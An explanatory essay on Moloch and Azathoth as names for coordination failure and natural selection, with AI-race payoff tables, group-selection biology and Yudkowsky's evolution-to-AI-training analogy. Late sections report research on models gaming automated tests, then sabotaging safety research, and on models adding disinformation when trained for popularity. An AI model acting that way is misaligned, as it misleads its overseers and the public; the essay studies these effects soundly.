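# Moloch and the blind idiot god: personifying coordination failure and evolution

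## What do Moloch and Azathoth stand for?

Rationalist and AI safety writers use the names Moloch and Azathoth for two processes that nobody directs. The rationalists are a loose community that grew up around blogs such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex and is interested in how people reason and, often, in the dangers of advanced AI. Moloch, the god of child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, stands for competition that pushes everyone into an outcome nearly all of them dislike. Azathoth, a mindless deity from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, stands for natural selection.

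Scott Alexander (2014) named the competition Moloch in *Meditations on Moloch*, published on Slate Star Codex. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written in *An Alien God* that if evolution were a god, it would be Lovecraft's "blind idiot God", Azathoth. Writers mostly use Moloch to explain why sensible people keep doing something harmful together, and Azathoth to warn against expecting foresight or kindness from evolution.

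AI researchers took up Moloch early. A blogger at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, wrote in *Moloch* that the institute might research the idea. The name is still in use. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, released *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode about a short film on the race to build AI.

### Two developers and a payoff table

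Moloch stands for coordination failure, in which people could all do better by acting together but each has reason not to. Game theorists usually illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor tempts each of two robbers to confess against the other. Rival AI developers are an equally good example.

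Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a new model. Each can be careful and spend more months on safety testing, or be hasty and release now. They choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each company, all things considered.

| | Birch is careful | Birch is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 5 |
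| **Alder is hasty** | Alder 5, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 3 for care and 5 for haste. If Birch is hasty, Alder gets 0 for care and 1 for haste. Alder does better with haste in both cases, so Alder doesn't need to guess what Birch will do or know what Birch wants. Birch can reason the same way, so both release early and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Taking turns being hasty would also be worse than both being careful, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

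The outcome in the bottom right corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash defined it in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), where he called it an equilibrium point. No other cell in the table is an equilibrium. From careful–careful, either company gains 2 by switching to haste. From either mixed cell, the careful company gains 1 by switching. From hasty–hasty, a company that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Nash's paper contains a game with the same structure but more extreme payoffs. Both players gain 1 if they cooperate and lose 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gains 10 and the other loses 10.

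Calling an outcome an equilibrium does not mean it is good. Both companies prefer the top left corner, and both may know that they do, but neither can get there alone. An outsider could get them there by changing the payoffs. If a regulator imposed a penalty worth 3 points on every hasty release, a hasty company would score 2 instead of 5 against a careful rival and −2 instead of 1 against a hasty one, so care would become the better choice in both cases. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, in the Financial Express, made this case for regulation in ordinary language: every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be cautious alone, and common rules would stop safety from being a competitive handicap.

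The table fits real AI companies only roughly, partly because they meet more than once, and players who will meet again can reward and punish each other. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash replied that this was no evidence about what would be rational in a single round.

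The payoffs may also be structured differently. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, much as in the table. If it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. In between, both are possible, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Whether firms race in this model therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is. It also depends on how much rivals can see, since Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for a while.

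The two-player race experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses different payoffs. A company earns 1.0 per round if both play safe and 2.0 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Within a round, unsafe play again earns more whatever the rival does, but there is no dilemma because two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. At the end of the race, however, each company's accumulated risk may wipe out everything it has earned. The term "AI race" can therefore refer to several different games, only some of which are prisoner's dilemmas.

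### Natural selection as a difference in copying rates

Natural selection happens without anyone choosing. Genes affect how organisms are built and how they behave, and a gene becomes more common if its effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation. Suppose that 1 percent of a population carries a variant, that carriers leave 5 percent more surviving offspring than the rest, and that offspring inherit their parent's variant. After about 94 generations half the population carries it, and after about 188 generations 99 percent does. Yudkowsky's example in *An Alien God* is the rattlesnake's rattle, which may well be useful to passers-by but can spread only if the genes that build it leave more copies of themselves among rattlesnakes.

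The same arithmetic applies to companies if successful ones can multiply. Suppose 99 percent of the firms in a large industry are careful and 1 percent are hasty. Firms meet rivals at random and earn the payoffs in the table above, and investors then fund imitators of each type in proportion to what that type earned. If a share *x* of the firms is careful, careful firms average 3*x* and hasty firms average 1 + 4*x*, which is more at every value of *x*. Hasty firms are in the majority after nine rounds and make up over 99 percent of the industry after thirteen, while the average payoff falls from about 3 to about 1. The industry reaches the same outcome as Alder and Birch, but without anyone having to compare the payoffs in the table.

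### An equilibrium trap is not a selection process

Writers who use the figures tend to treat two mechanisms as one. In an *equilibrium trap*, participants understand where they are heading and dislike it, but none of them can improve matters by stopping alone. In a *selection process*, those that fail to compete shrink or disappear, whether or not anyone understands what is happening. Alexander counts both the prisoner's dilemma, which is an equilibrium trap, and cancer, which is a selection process among cells that foresee nothing, as examples of Moloch.

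One reason the two are easy to confuse is that they can end in the same place. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, point out that Nash equilibria can come from well-informed decision makers and also from the population dynamics of microorganisms. Their own experiment fell somewhere between. They turned the prisoner's dilemma into a physical task in which two people vied for control while trying to spend little effort, and most pairs settled into the equilibrium. When one person played both sides, using both hands, the hands found the cooperative solution. (A single decision maker with control of both moves has no coordination problem to solve.)

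It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether deliberate choice or selection is at work. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development against a partner. Their preregistered prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful failed. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60. In exploratory analyses, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. That looks like people reacting to a rival, but a model in which strategies spread according to their payoffs also reproduced the broad pattern across risk levels. The fit is loose evidence, since the best-fitting version had very weak selection and considerable random noise. It does suggest that a selection model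 can reproduce the results of deliberate choice closely enough to mislead.

The distinction matters most when someone proposes a solution. People in an equilibrium trap still want the better outcome and will accept an enforceable agreement to get it. An agreement among today's participants does much less against selection, because a newcomer who hasn't signed can grow at their expense. Once selection has run long enough, nobody who cared about the lost value is left to ask for an agreement. A real industry could easily have both problems. Executives may dislike a race but stay in it, while investors and engineers gradually move to whichever rival is ahead.

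### Pressure, persons and villains

Both mechanisms involve *optimization pressure*, the tendency of a process to favour whatever scores higher on some measure, whether or not anyone chose the measure. Nobody chose reproductive success as the measure for genes, but El and Zou chose popularity as the measure in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small language models write competing sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, let twenty simulated audience members pick their favourites, and trained each model on the winning messages. After one form of this training, one model, Qwen, won about 57.5 percent of social media contests against its untrained self. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, although the training rewarded only popularity. El and Zou report that such behaviour appeared even when they told models to stay truthful.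 But the other model, Llama, produced less disinformation on social media after the same form of training, down from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

*Personification* means describing something that has no mind as if it were a person with aims. "Evolution wants us to crave sugar" is a mild case, and "Moloch demands that the labs skip their tests" is a stronger one. Either sentence may be harmless shorthand if the speaker can restate it in terms of copying rates or payoffs. Personification overlaps with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But a writer can personify a process without predicting anything.

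*Villain framing* means explaining a harm by an agent's bad intentions. It differs from personification because the agent may be a real person. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the *Straits Times*, gives two accounts of the AI race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and had just left Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were gambling with people's lives. Kim describes an arms race in which no one wants to be the first to ease up. Coxon accuses the companies of recklessness rather than malice, but still places the fault in their conduct, while Kim places it in their situation.

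The two accounts can both be true, because the payoffs in a game already include whatever the players care about, so better motives could change the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms in their model count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and note that firms that also counted losses to society would find restraint easier to sustain. The prisoner's dilemma shows only that a bad outcome everybody dislikes is not, by itself, evidence that anybody intended it.

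People who like the figures value them largely for getting this point across. They argue that a name like Moloch condenses payoffs, equilibria and selection into something people can remember and reason with. Responding to Alexander's essay, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one", and that gathering the dynamics under one name had fundamentally changed how they saw it.

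The claim against the figures is that they bring back the enemy with intentions that they were meant to remove. A reader who has just learned that no one is in charge now has a named demon to think about, and may start asking what it wants and how to defeat it. The useful questions are who would have to agree to what, and who could enforce it. The claims for and against the figures could both be true of the same reader.

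## Why did Yudkowsky call evolution a blind idiot god?

In H. P. Lovecraft's stories, Azathoth sits at the centre of the universe, immensely powerful and entirely mindless. *The Haunter of the Dark* (1936) surrounds it with mindless dancers and the monotonous piping of a flute. Azathoth has no plans for human beings, cruel or otherwise. Yudkowsky borrowed this description, including the piping, near the end of *An Alien God* (2007), a blog post about a mistake he thought people who accept evolution still make.

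The mistake Yudkowsky describes is to treat evolution as a source of purpose that can produce any useful feature. One of his examples is Storm, a film superhero who can throw lightning because of a single mutation. He thinks that when people call a gene "helpful" without asking whether it helps to copy itself, they reason as if a being outside nature looked over the animals, decided what would be good for them and promoted the right genes. He calls this imaginary being the Evolution Fairy, though hardly anyone would say that it exists.

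### Predictions that the name rules out

The biologist George Williams remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes grow rattles for the benefit of humans, as a warning. But a gene for rattles spreads only by being copied among rattlesnakes, so a biologist has to explain how the rattle helps the snake. Yudkowsky suggests that large animals may avoid stepping on a snake they can hear, or that the rattle may draw an attacker's attention away from the head. He argues that a theory allowing any useful feature would be worthless because it would explain a toaster as easily as a tree.

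Under the rule, a gene can also spread by making its carrier unselfish. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes an animal give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. A brother has about an even chance of carrying the same rare variant, so the variant gains an average of one and a half units for each one it loses.

Foxes and rabbits are hard to explain as the work of a single designer, because a fox's body looks designed to catch rabbits and a rabbit's body looks designed to escape foxes. Yudkowsky compares such a designer to an engineer who builds a toaster with one part to get electricity to the coils and another to stop it. He jokes that a crowd of rival gods would fit the evidence better than one. Evolution produces these conflicting designs because gene frequencies change separately in each breeding population. Fox genes that build better hunters become more common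 among foxes, rabbit genes that build better runners become more common among rabbits, and nothing reconciles the two.

Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will not reproduce again, so a quick or painless death would not reduce their number of offspring, and a kind designer would surely provide one. But a gene that made the death painless would not leave extra copies of itself, so selection neither favours the suffering nor removes it. Darwin, who also personified nature and later defended doing so, had been troubled by wasps whose larvae eat living caterpillars. Yudkowsky comments that a human opponent would be easy to persuade in such cases, because mercy would require so little, but there is "no one to argue with".

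The human retina shows evolution's lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells lie at the back, and the nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a gap that causes the blind spot. Some other animals have eyes with the nerve fibres behind the light-sensitive cells. Rewiring ours that way would take many coordinated changes, and an animal with a half-rewired retina would be blind, so selection would eliminate the early changes before the later ones could make them useful. The layout may be less harmful than this example suggests, since Franze and colleagues reported in *Müller Cells Are Living Optical Fibers in the Vertebrate Retina* (2007) that Müller cells guide light through the layers in front. Even so, the blind spot remains, and selection still wouldn't preserve a half-rewired retina.

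Yudkowsky deliberately compared evolution to a god because of what it can build. Mutation is random but selection is not, and over millions of years a small correlation between genes and offspring builds eyes and wings. In that respect, he writes, evolution is closer to a god than to static on a television screen. The words "blind idiot" make clear that this power has no mind behind it. The name also makes a certain kind of bad reasoning easy to notice. "Evolution would do this for the good of the species" sounds scientific, but the same claim sounds absurd when "Azathoth" replaces "evolution."

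### The biologists who expected restraint

Professional biologists had made the same mistake. In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals commonly give up some reproduction so that their group does not outgrow its food supply. The idea spread beyond zoology. According to John Tooby, in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, the anthropologist Marvin Harris once explained warfare and male supremacy as forms of population control that selection between cultures had favoured.

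Yudkowsky retells the episode in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), using foxes and rabbits. If foxes breed freely, they may eat all the rabbits and starve, so restraint would be good for foxes as a whole. But when a fox that limits its breeding leaves rabbits uneaten, nearby foxes that don't will eat them and raise more cubs. So genes for restraint become rarer within the group, even while the group benefits from them.

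Restraint could still spread if groups of restrained foxes survived more often and sent out more colonists. This is *group selection*, in which some populations persist or multiply at the expense of others. Yudkowsky gives the condition as

C / B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the fox that practises it, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is how closely related neighbours are on average. Suppose restraint costs a fox one surviving cub and lets its neighbours raise three more between them. C/B is then one third, so the gene spreads only if average relatedness is above one third. A neighbourhood of full siblings, at one half, would qualify. Half-siblings, at one quarter, would not.

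He also cites a simulation in which altruists and selfish animals coexist. Each group has 25 members, altruists lose 3 percent of their fitness, all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish groups, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. If the groups have 50 members instead, or if altruists lose 6 percent, the selfish animals take over completely. Foxes would have to live in very small, closely related groups for restraint to survive under these conditions.

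Ordinary selection on individuals can explain some behaviour that looks like restraint, without any benefit to the group. A bird that lays four large eggs instead of eight small ones may be leaving as many surviving chicks as it can, because large eggs survive better. According to Yudkowsky, observation did more than mathematics to settle the dispute, because predators turned out not to hold back and their populations do crash. He gives little evidence for this and admits that he has forgotten which species the argument was about.

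### What Wade's beetles did

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory. He kept many separate populations of flour beetles and selected among them every 37 days (Wade 1976, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*). In one treatment he bred from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. A control series showed what selection among individuals would do by itself.

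After nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to a summary in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). The control populations had shrunk from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to strong selection among individuals. Traits that helped a beetle against its neighbours had evidently made the populations smaller, although nobody was selecting for that.

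In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky wrote that the adult beetles in the small populations had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". He thought this was obvious in retrospect, because selection for low numbers would favour eating other beetles' young over having fewer of one's own.

The paper he cites does not support that as a general description. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked the paper for *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024), an essay on Yudkowsky's distrust of nature. He reports in a footnote that adults from the small-population treatment ate eggs and larvae at lower average rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-population treatment. He found nothing in the paper about female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues do say that cannibalism was higher under selection for small populations, but only in passing, in a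 paper about self-replicating computer programs, and they may be drawing on later work.

Wade was surprised that, on average, the small populations looked no worse than the controls on the traits he had measured. He found the explanation by examining the populations one at a time. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, differences that the averages obscured. He concluded that a population could stay small in many ways.

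Yudkowsky was right that selection for small populations can produce cannibals, but he shouldn't have presented cannibalism as the only result. The populations with lower fertility are a particular problem for his account, because laying fewer eggs is close to the outcome he had ruled out. Their lower fertility was still not the voluntary restraint Wynne-Edwards had imagined. Wade had also imposed selection between populations far more strictly than nature usually does, and even then lower fertility was only one of several responses.

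In *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a different objection, that group selection had worked if the populations stayed small, whether or not cannibalism was the means. That is correct about the experiment, but Yudkowsky denied only that group selection was likely to produce restraint in wild predators, not that it was possible.

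Scientists still disagree about whether group selection matters in nature. Tooby counts the move away from it among the great advances in biology since Darwin. According to a University of Utah lecture, most biologists doubt its importance in nature, but it proved more powerful in flour beetles than models had predicted. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, David Sloan Wilson, who has defended group selection for decades, attributes the difference to the models' assumption of simple genes for selfishness or altruism. In real groups, he argues, small genetic differences can grow into large ones as the members interact.

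Wilson's favourite experiment also shows that selection between groups can have pleasant results. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to raise egg production in caged hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were the most aggressive hens and laid more by suppressing their cage-mates. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages instead, production rose 160 percent in six generations and the hens were peaceful. Someone who had learned from Azathoth only that nature is horrible would have predicted the second result badly. It is safer to work out exactly what is being selected for, and then consider every way of scoring well on it.

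### From contraception to AI

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why natural selection did not produce people who care about inclusive genetic fitness, which is how many copies their genes leave, counting copies in relatives. Selection favoured human genes by this measure, yet people use contraception, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

His answer begins with animals that could not plan far enough ahead to see that eating sugary food in autumn may lead to stored fat, survival through winter, mating in spring and offspring in summer. But genes could build brains that found sugar rewarding. The reward was closely tied to something the animal could do immediately and, in the conditions of the time, loosely tied to having descendants. Similar rewards evolved for sex, status, curiosity and caring for children.

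When human ancestors became better at planning, they used the new ability to get the rewards they already had. Selection could not replace all those rewards with a single desire for genetic fitness, because that would have meant rebuilding the brain's motivations at once. It cannot turn the retina round for the same reason. People eventually became clever enough to get the rewards without their old consequences, through contraception and sweets, and learning about evolution did not make them want genetic fitness instead.

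Yudkowsky ended *An Alien God* by saying that he liked having a creator he could outwit, and he thinks a future full of efficient replicators would be worthless. In arguments about AI, though, humans take the creator's place. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison between evolution and AI training central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system performs well in training, but they do not write its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system may therefore pursue all sorts of things that merely went along with good performance. One of their human examples is sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They expect a much more capable AI to find its own equivalents of sucralose, and to have little use for people in getting them.

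Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has argued in several LessWrong posts, including *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), that the comparison conflates two kinds of learning. Selection shaped the genes that set up the brain's rewards and ways of learning. Each person then learned from experience, and selection could not correct what they learned during their lifetime. On Pope's account, a modern person who loves ice cream has a new mind that grew up with ice cream and found it rewarding, rather than a Stone Age mind transferred to a new environment. AI developers, by contrast, train a system's behaviour directly and can reward or penalize each thing it does.

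This is a serious objection to treating human history as one long training run. Part of the comparison still holds, because selection shaped the taste for sweetness under old conditions and that taste now operates under new ones. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a badly chosen reward. Developers do sometimes make that mistake, but they can also notice it and change the reward before they release the system.

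Others dispute how far people have departed from what selection favoured. One example is the 2024 LessWrong post *Evolution Did a Surprising Good Job at Aligning Humans...to Social Status*. People still seek status in offices and on social media, settings their distant ancestors never encountered, so at least one fairly abstract motive has survived a drastic change in conditions, as has love of one's children. The human population of more than eight billion is weaker evidence for either side, because fitness is relative and a growing species can be full of individuals who have fewer children than they could.

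Yudkowsky's explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* also fits AI less well than it fits people. He blames evolution's stupidity and the inability of early brains to represent a distant goal. A language model that has read most of the internet can represent what its developers want quite well, and Carlsmith notes that everyone in this debate expects advanced AI to understand human values. A model could still understand those values without caring about them, just as people who have studied biology can understand fitness without caring about maximizing it. But training can draw on a model's existing concept of honesty or helpfulness, whereas early brains had no concept of fitness that selection could have turned into a motive.

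### The argument without a god

*Thou Art Godshatter* calls fitness the "sole and absolute obsession" of the blind idiot god, although *An Alien God*, written the same month, had insisted that evolution has no mind that could be obsessed. The phrase is plainly a joke, but it makes the argument about AI sound stronger than it is by suggesting that a powerful being tried and failed to make creatures in its own image.

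The argument can be stated without attributing a wish to evolution. When a process selects on one measure, its products come to pursue things that correlated with a high score under the conditions of selection. If conditions change, those things may stop correlating with a high score, and the products may keep pursuing them anyway.

We can see how this happens by comparing two hypothetical designs for a decision maker. The first works out what would raise the measure and does it, but the extra reasoning lowers its score by 2 points. The second follows a simple correlate, such as sweetness, that gives the right answer 99% of the time under old conditions and 50% of the time under new ones.

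| | Score under old conditions | Score under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursues the measure itself** | 98 | 98 |
| **Pursues the correlate** | 99 | 50 |

Selection under the old conditions favours the correlate by a single point and is unaffected by its 48-point deficit under the new ones. If a share *q* of the cases used for selection come from the new conditions, the correlate scores 99 − 49*q*, which falls below 98 once *q* is more than 1/49, or about 2 percent. A little variety in training therefore reverses the result, provided that somebody knows which variety to include and that a design pursuing the measure itself is available to be selected, but human evolution met neither condition.

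Langosco, Koch and colleagues observed something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still playing skilfully. When they placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. The agent's failure supports Yudkowsky and Soares with evidence that doesn't depend on evolution. But the experimenters could fix the problem once they knew about it, which supports the critics.

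The measure may not even determine what a system learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks where it could cheat to pass the automated tests. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in unrelated situations and sometimes tried to sabotage research on AI safety. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same reward for the same conduct led to quite different behaviour elsewhere. This makes it harder to infer a system's motives from its training score, but it also suggests that training instructions can influence those motives.

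The central warning therefore survives the restatement. High scores in training do not show what a system will pursue in new conditions, and a system that understands what its makers intended need not adopt their intentions. Human beings are a real example of both, whether or not evolution resembles AI training in other ways. (Biologists disagree about whether selection maximizes anything at all, but the warning needs only a process that favours higher scores.)

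The claim that evolution failed is mistaken. Kaj Sotala argued in *Genetic Fitness Is a Measure of Selection Strength, Not the Selection Target* (2023) that selection favours particular traits in particular circumstances, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so. On that view, contraception did not defeat evolution's goal, because evolution had no goal. Human history therefore cannot show how often designers fail to get what they want. AI developers do want something, and they can test a system, look inside it and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that testing covers only the conditions developers can create, and that a sufficiently capable system might meet the decisive new ones after it is too powerful to correct. That reply depends on how quickly AI improves and how well researchers can detect its motives, and the examples of condoms and sugar provide no evidence about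 either.

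## Why did Alexander name coordination failure Moloch?

Alexander took Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", seven years after Yudkowsky took Azathoth from Lovecraft's fiction. Lovecraft invented Azathoth, but the name Moloch is more than two thousand years old, and scholars still disagree about whether it was ever the name of a god.

### A god or a kind of sacrifice

The name, which English Bibles often spell Molech, appears eight times in the standard Hebrew text of the Bible. Five are in Leviticus, whose laws forbid Israelites to give their children "to Molech". In 2 Kings, King Josiah wrecks the site near Jerusalem where parents had made their children pass through fire. Rabbis and modern scholars have argued over whether the parents killed the children or only passed them over a flame, according to Mosaic's *Ancient Near Eastern Pagans May Have Practiced Child Sacrifice* (2024).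 In *Child Sacrifice in Ancient Israel*, Dewrell (2017) reports that scholars generally agree that some Israelites sacrificed children, but agree little about how many did so or to which god.

Scholars took Molech to be a foreign god until 1935, when Otto Eissfeldt published a book whose German title announced the end of the god Moloch (Patheos, *Child Sacrifice, A Traditional Religious Practice in Ancient Israel*). In Punic, the language of Carthage and other Phoenician colonies, the consonants *mlk* named a type of offering. Eissfeldt argued that the Hebrew word meant the same, and that parents therefore gave a child "as a *molk*-offering" rather than "to Molech". *Molekh* (Vainstub, 2024) describes finds at Carthage that fit this reading. Archaeologists uncovered the remains of thousands of babies offered to the god Baal and his consort Tanit, with inscriptions that use *mlk* for the offering.

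John Day and George Heider objected that one verse in Leviticus condemns people who go "whoring" after Molech, which sounds like the worship of a rival god. Eissfeldt's defenders reply that people can also stray after a forbidden rite. In *Burning Issues* (2016), Anthony Frendo says he thinks Molech was a deity, but that in several passages the word was originally *melek*, "king", a title for various gods including Baal and Yahweh. Dewrell accepts the link with the Punic rite and thinks the Israelites who practised it were probably sacrificing to Yahweh.

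If Eissfeldt was right, readers of the Bible mistook a practice for a god long before Alexander deliberately personified a process. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on whether Eissfeldt was right. Alexander describes Moloch as a god who grants victory in war in exchange for children, though none of the biblical verses that name Molech describes such a bargain. Similar exchanges appear elsewhere. Dewrell notes that Punic parents made offerings in connection with vows, and that in the Bible a king of Moab sacrifices his firstborn son during a siege that looks hopeless.

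### From idol to machine to poem

Later writers gave Moloch a physical form. An early medieval Jewish commentary describes an idol with a calf's face and outstretched hands, in which worshippers placed their offerings to burn. These details probably come from Greek accounts of Carthage. In *Paradise Lost* (1667), John Milton made Moloch a fallen angel who argues for open war against heaven. By the nineteenth century, writers were using the name for anything that consumed human lives, including war and the industrial city.

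In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the hero has a vision in which a huge machine becomes the face of Moloch and chains drag workers into the fire inside its mouth. Ginsberg credited the film with influencing part II of "Howl", which he wrote in 1955. Part I mourns brilliant friends ruined by madness and poverty. Part II opens by asking what "sphinx of cement and aluminum" broke open their skulls and ate their imagination. The answer is "Moloch!", and the many exclamations that follow identify Moloch with prisons, armies, governments, banks and apartment blocks. In 2025 the linguist Mark Liberman wondered on the blog Language Log why El and Zou had named a paper about AI after a Canaanite god. He traced the name through Alexander to Ginsberg and counted 39 Molochs in part II.

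Commentators often take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thinks this is a large part of the meaning but doesn't quite fit, since it is hard to see why capitalism's fate should be "a cloud of sexless hydrogen". His own reading, that Moloch is coordination failure, fits better with the line in which people break their backs lifting Moloch to heaven, because the victims themselves keep him there.

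### The country that gives itself electric shocks

*Meditations on Moloch* begins with the question "what does it?", meaning what is responsible for prisons and asylums when the earth could be fair and everyone wise. Alexander credits the question to C. S. Lewis, but Liberman could not find the work Alexander names and concluded that the credit was a joke. Alexander also recounts a scene from the *Principia Discordia*, the comic scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to the goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another, and she asks what is wrong with that if it's what they want. He protests that everybody hates it, and she tells him that then they should stop.

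To show how a system that everyone hates can persist, Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. And if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. The second rule applies to itself, so a citizen who refuses to join a killing becomes the next victim. Even the leaders hate the arrangement, but citizens who expect the others to follow the rules will shock themselves and help with the killings to avoid being killed. The system can continue without a tyrant and without benefiting anyone.

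This is a Nash equilibrium, but it differs from the one that traps Alder and Birch. Alder does better with haste whatever Birch does, whereas obeying benefits a citizen of the shock country only while enough others are ready to punish disobedience. If everyone stopped obeying at once, nobody would have any reason to start again, so a change in what the citizens expect of one another would be enough to free them.

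In a long reply to Alexander, the blogger Nintil imagines how that change might begin. One evening a citizen tells her relatives over dinner that the system is nonsense. They know they are supposed to kill her, but they agree with her, and relatives don't really expect one another to kill, so the rule no longer works within the family. Its members then talk to friends one at a time, and the idea spreads until the system collapses. Nintil concedes that Alexander's conclusion would follow in a formal model containing only the two rules, but objects that real people also have families and friends.

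The dinner works because it creates *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The relatives hear the same words together and see one another agree.

One-to-one conversations don't have this effect on a whole country. Suppose each of a hundred citizens will refuse to join a killing only if sure that more than half the country will refuse too. Sixty of them meet privately in pairs, and each pair agrees that the rules are hateful. Sixty refusals would be enough, but each person knows about only one other, so all sixty would still take part in the next killing. If the same sixty had met in one hall and agreed aloud to refuse, they could have done so safely. Private talk can help prepare a revolt, but the dissenters eventually need to learn how many they are.

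Talking is also dangerous. If one in a hundred confidants would report the speaker, a hundred separate conversations have about a 37 percent chance of all going unreported. People can reduce the risk by starting with those they trust most, as Nintil's family does, but the idea eventually has to spread beyond the family. Nintil names religious sects and North Korea as the closest real cases, and points out that people there have little independent information and that people who do understand their situation sometimes rebel, even when no individual seems to have an incentive to.

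So Nintil gives a good reason to doubt that the shock country would last among people with private homes and relatives they trust. Alexander admits that the example is contrived. But the same remedy would do little for Alder and Birch. Their managers could have dinner together, agree that racing is foolish and each know that the other meant it, but each company would still earn more by releasing early. Common knowledge helps people whose only obstacle is what they expect of one another, but it doesn't remove an incentive to cheat.

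Nintil also thinks that a little altruism would help a lot, and suggests replacing Alexander's apparent assumption of 100 percent selfishness with 95 percent. That might be enough to stop a family in the shock country from enforcing the rules on one another at dinner, but Alder would still choose haste in its payoff table with Birch. If Alder gives 95 percent of the weight to its own payoff and 5 percent to Birch's, it values haste at 4.75 and care at 3 when Birch is careful. Its selfishness would have to fall to 60 percent before care was equally attractive. Nintil's better reply to cases like this is that most real dilemmas repeat, so people have reason to consider how their choices will affect later rounds.

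### Trading away a value

Nobody in the shock country gets ahead by taking extra shocks, but most of Alexander's essay is about competition, and he gives a general rule for it. People, firms or animals compete for something and get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper and the others lose out, until everyone still competing has made the same sacrifice. Their relative positions are then about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Alexander calls this a *multipolar trap*.

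Alexander's clearest illustration is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to look for more food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tried to revive it would die out. This is a selection process rather than an equilibrium trap. Alexander gives fourteen examples, from polluted fish farms to the United States Congress, and thinks that in the last four the competition is mild enough that it causes waste but not ruin.

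Alexander then describes looking down on Las Vegas from a tall building and feeling that he saw Moloch. He could think of no philosophy that would recommend building an indoor replica of ancient Rome in a desert. He attributes the casinos to a quirk in how brains respond to rewards, uneven regulation and entrepreneurs who saw a way to become slightly richer. He argues that we can predict a civilization's institutions from its incentives, just as we can predict a river's course from the shape of the land. Nintil doubts this because people respond differently to the same incentives, and says that giving Liberia the incentives of Finland would not produce a Nordic paradise.

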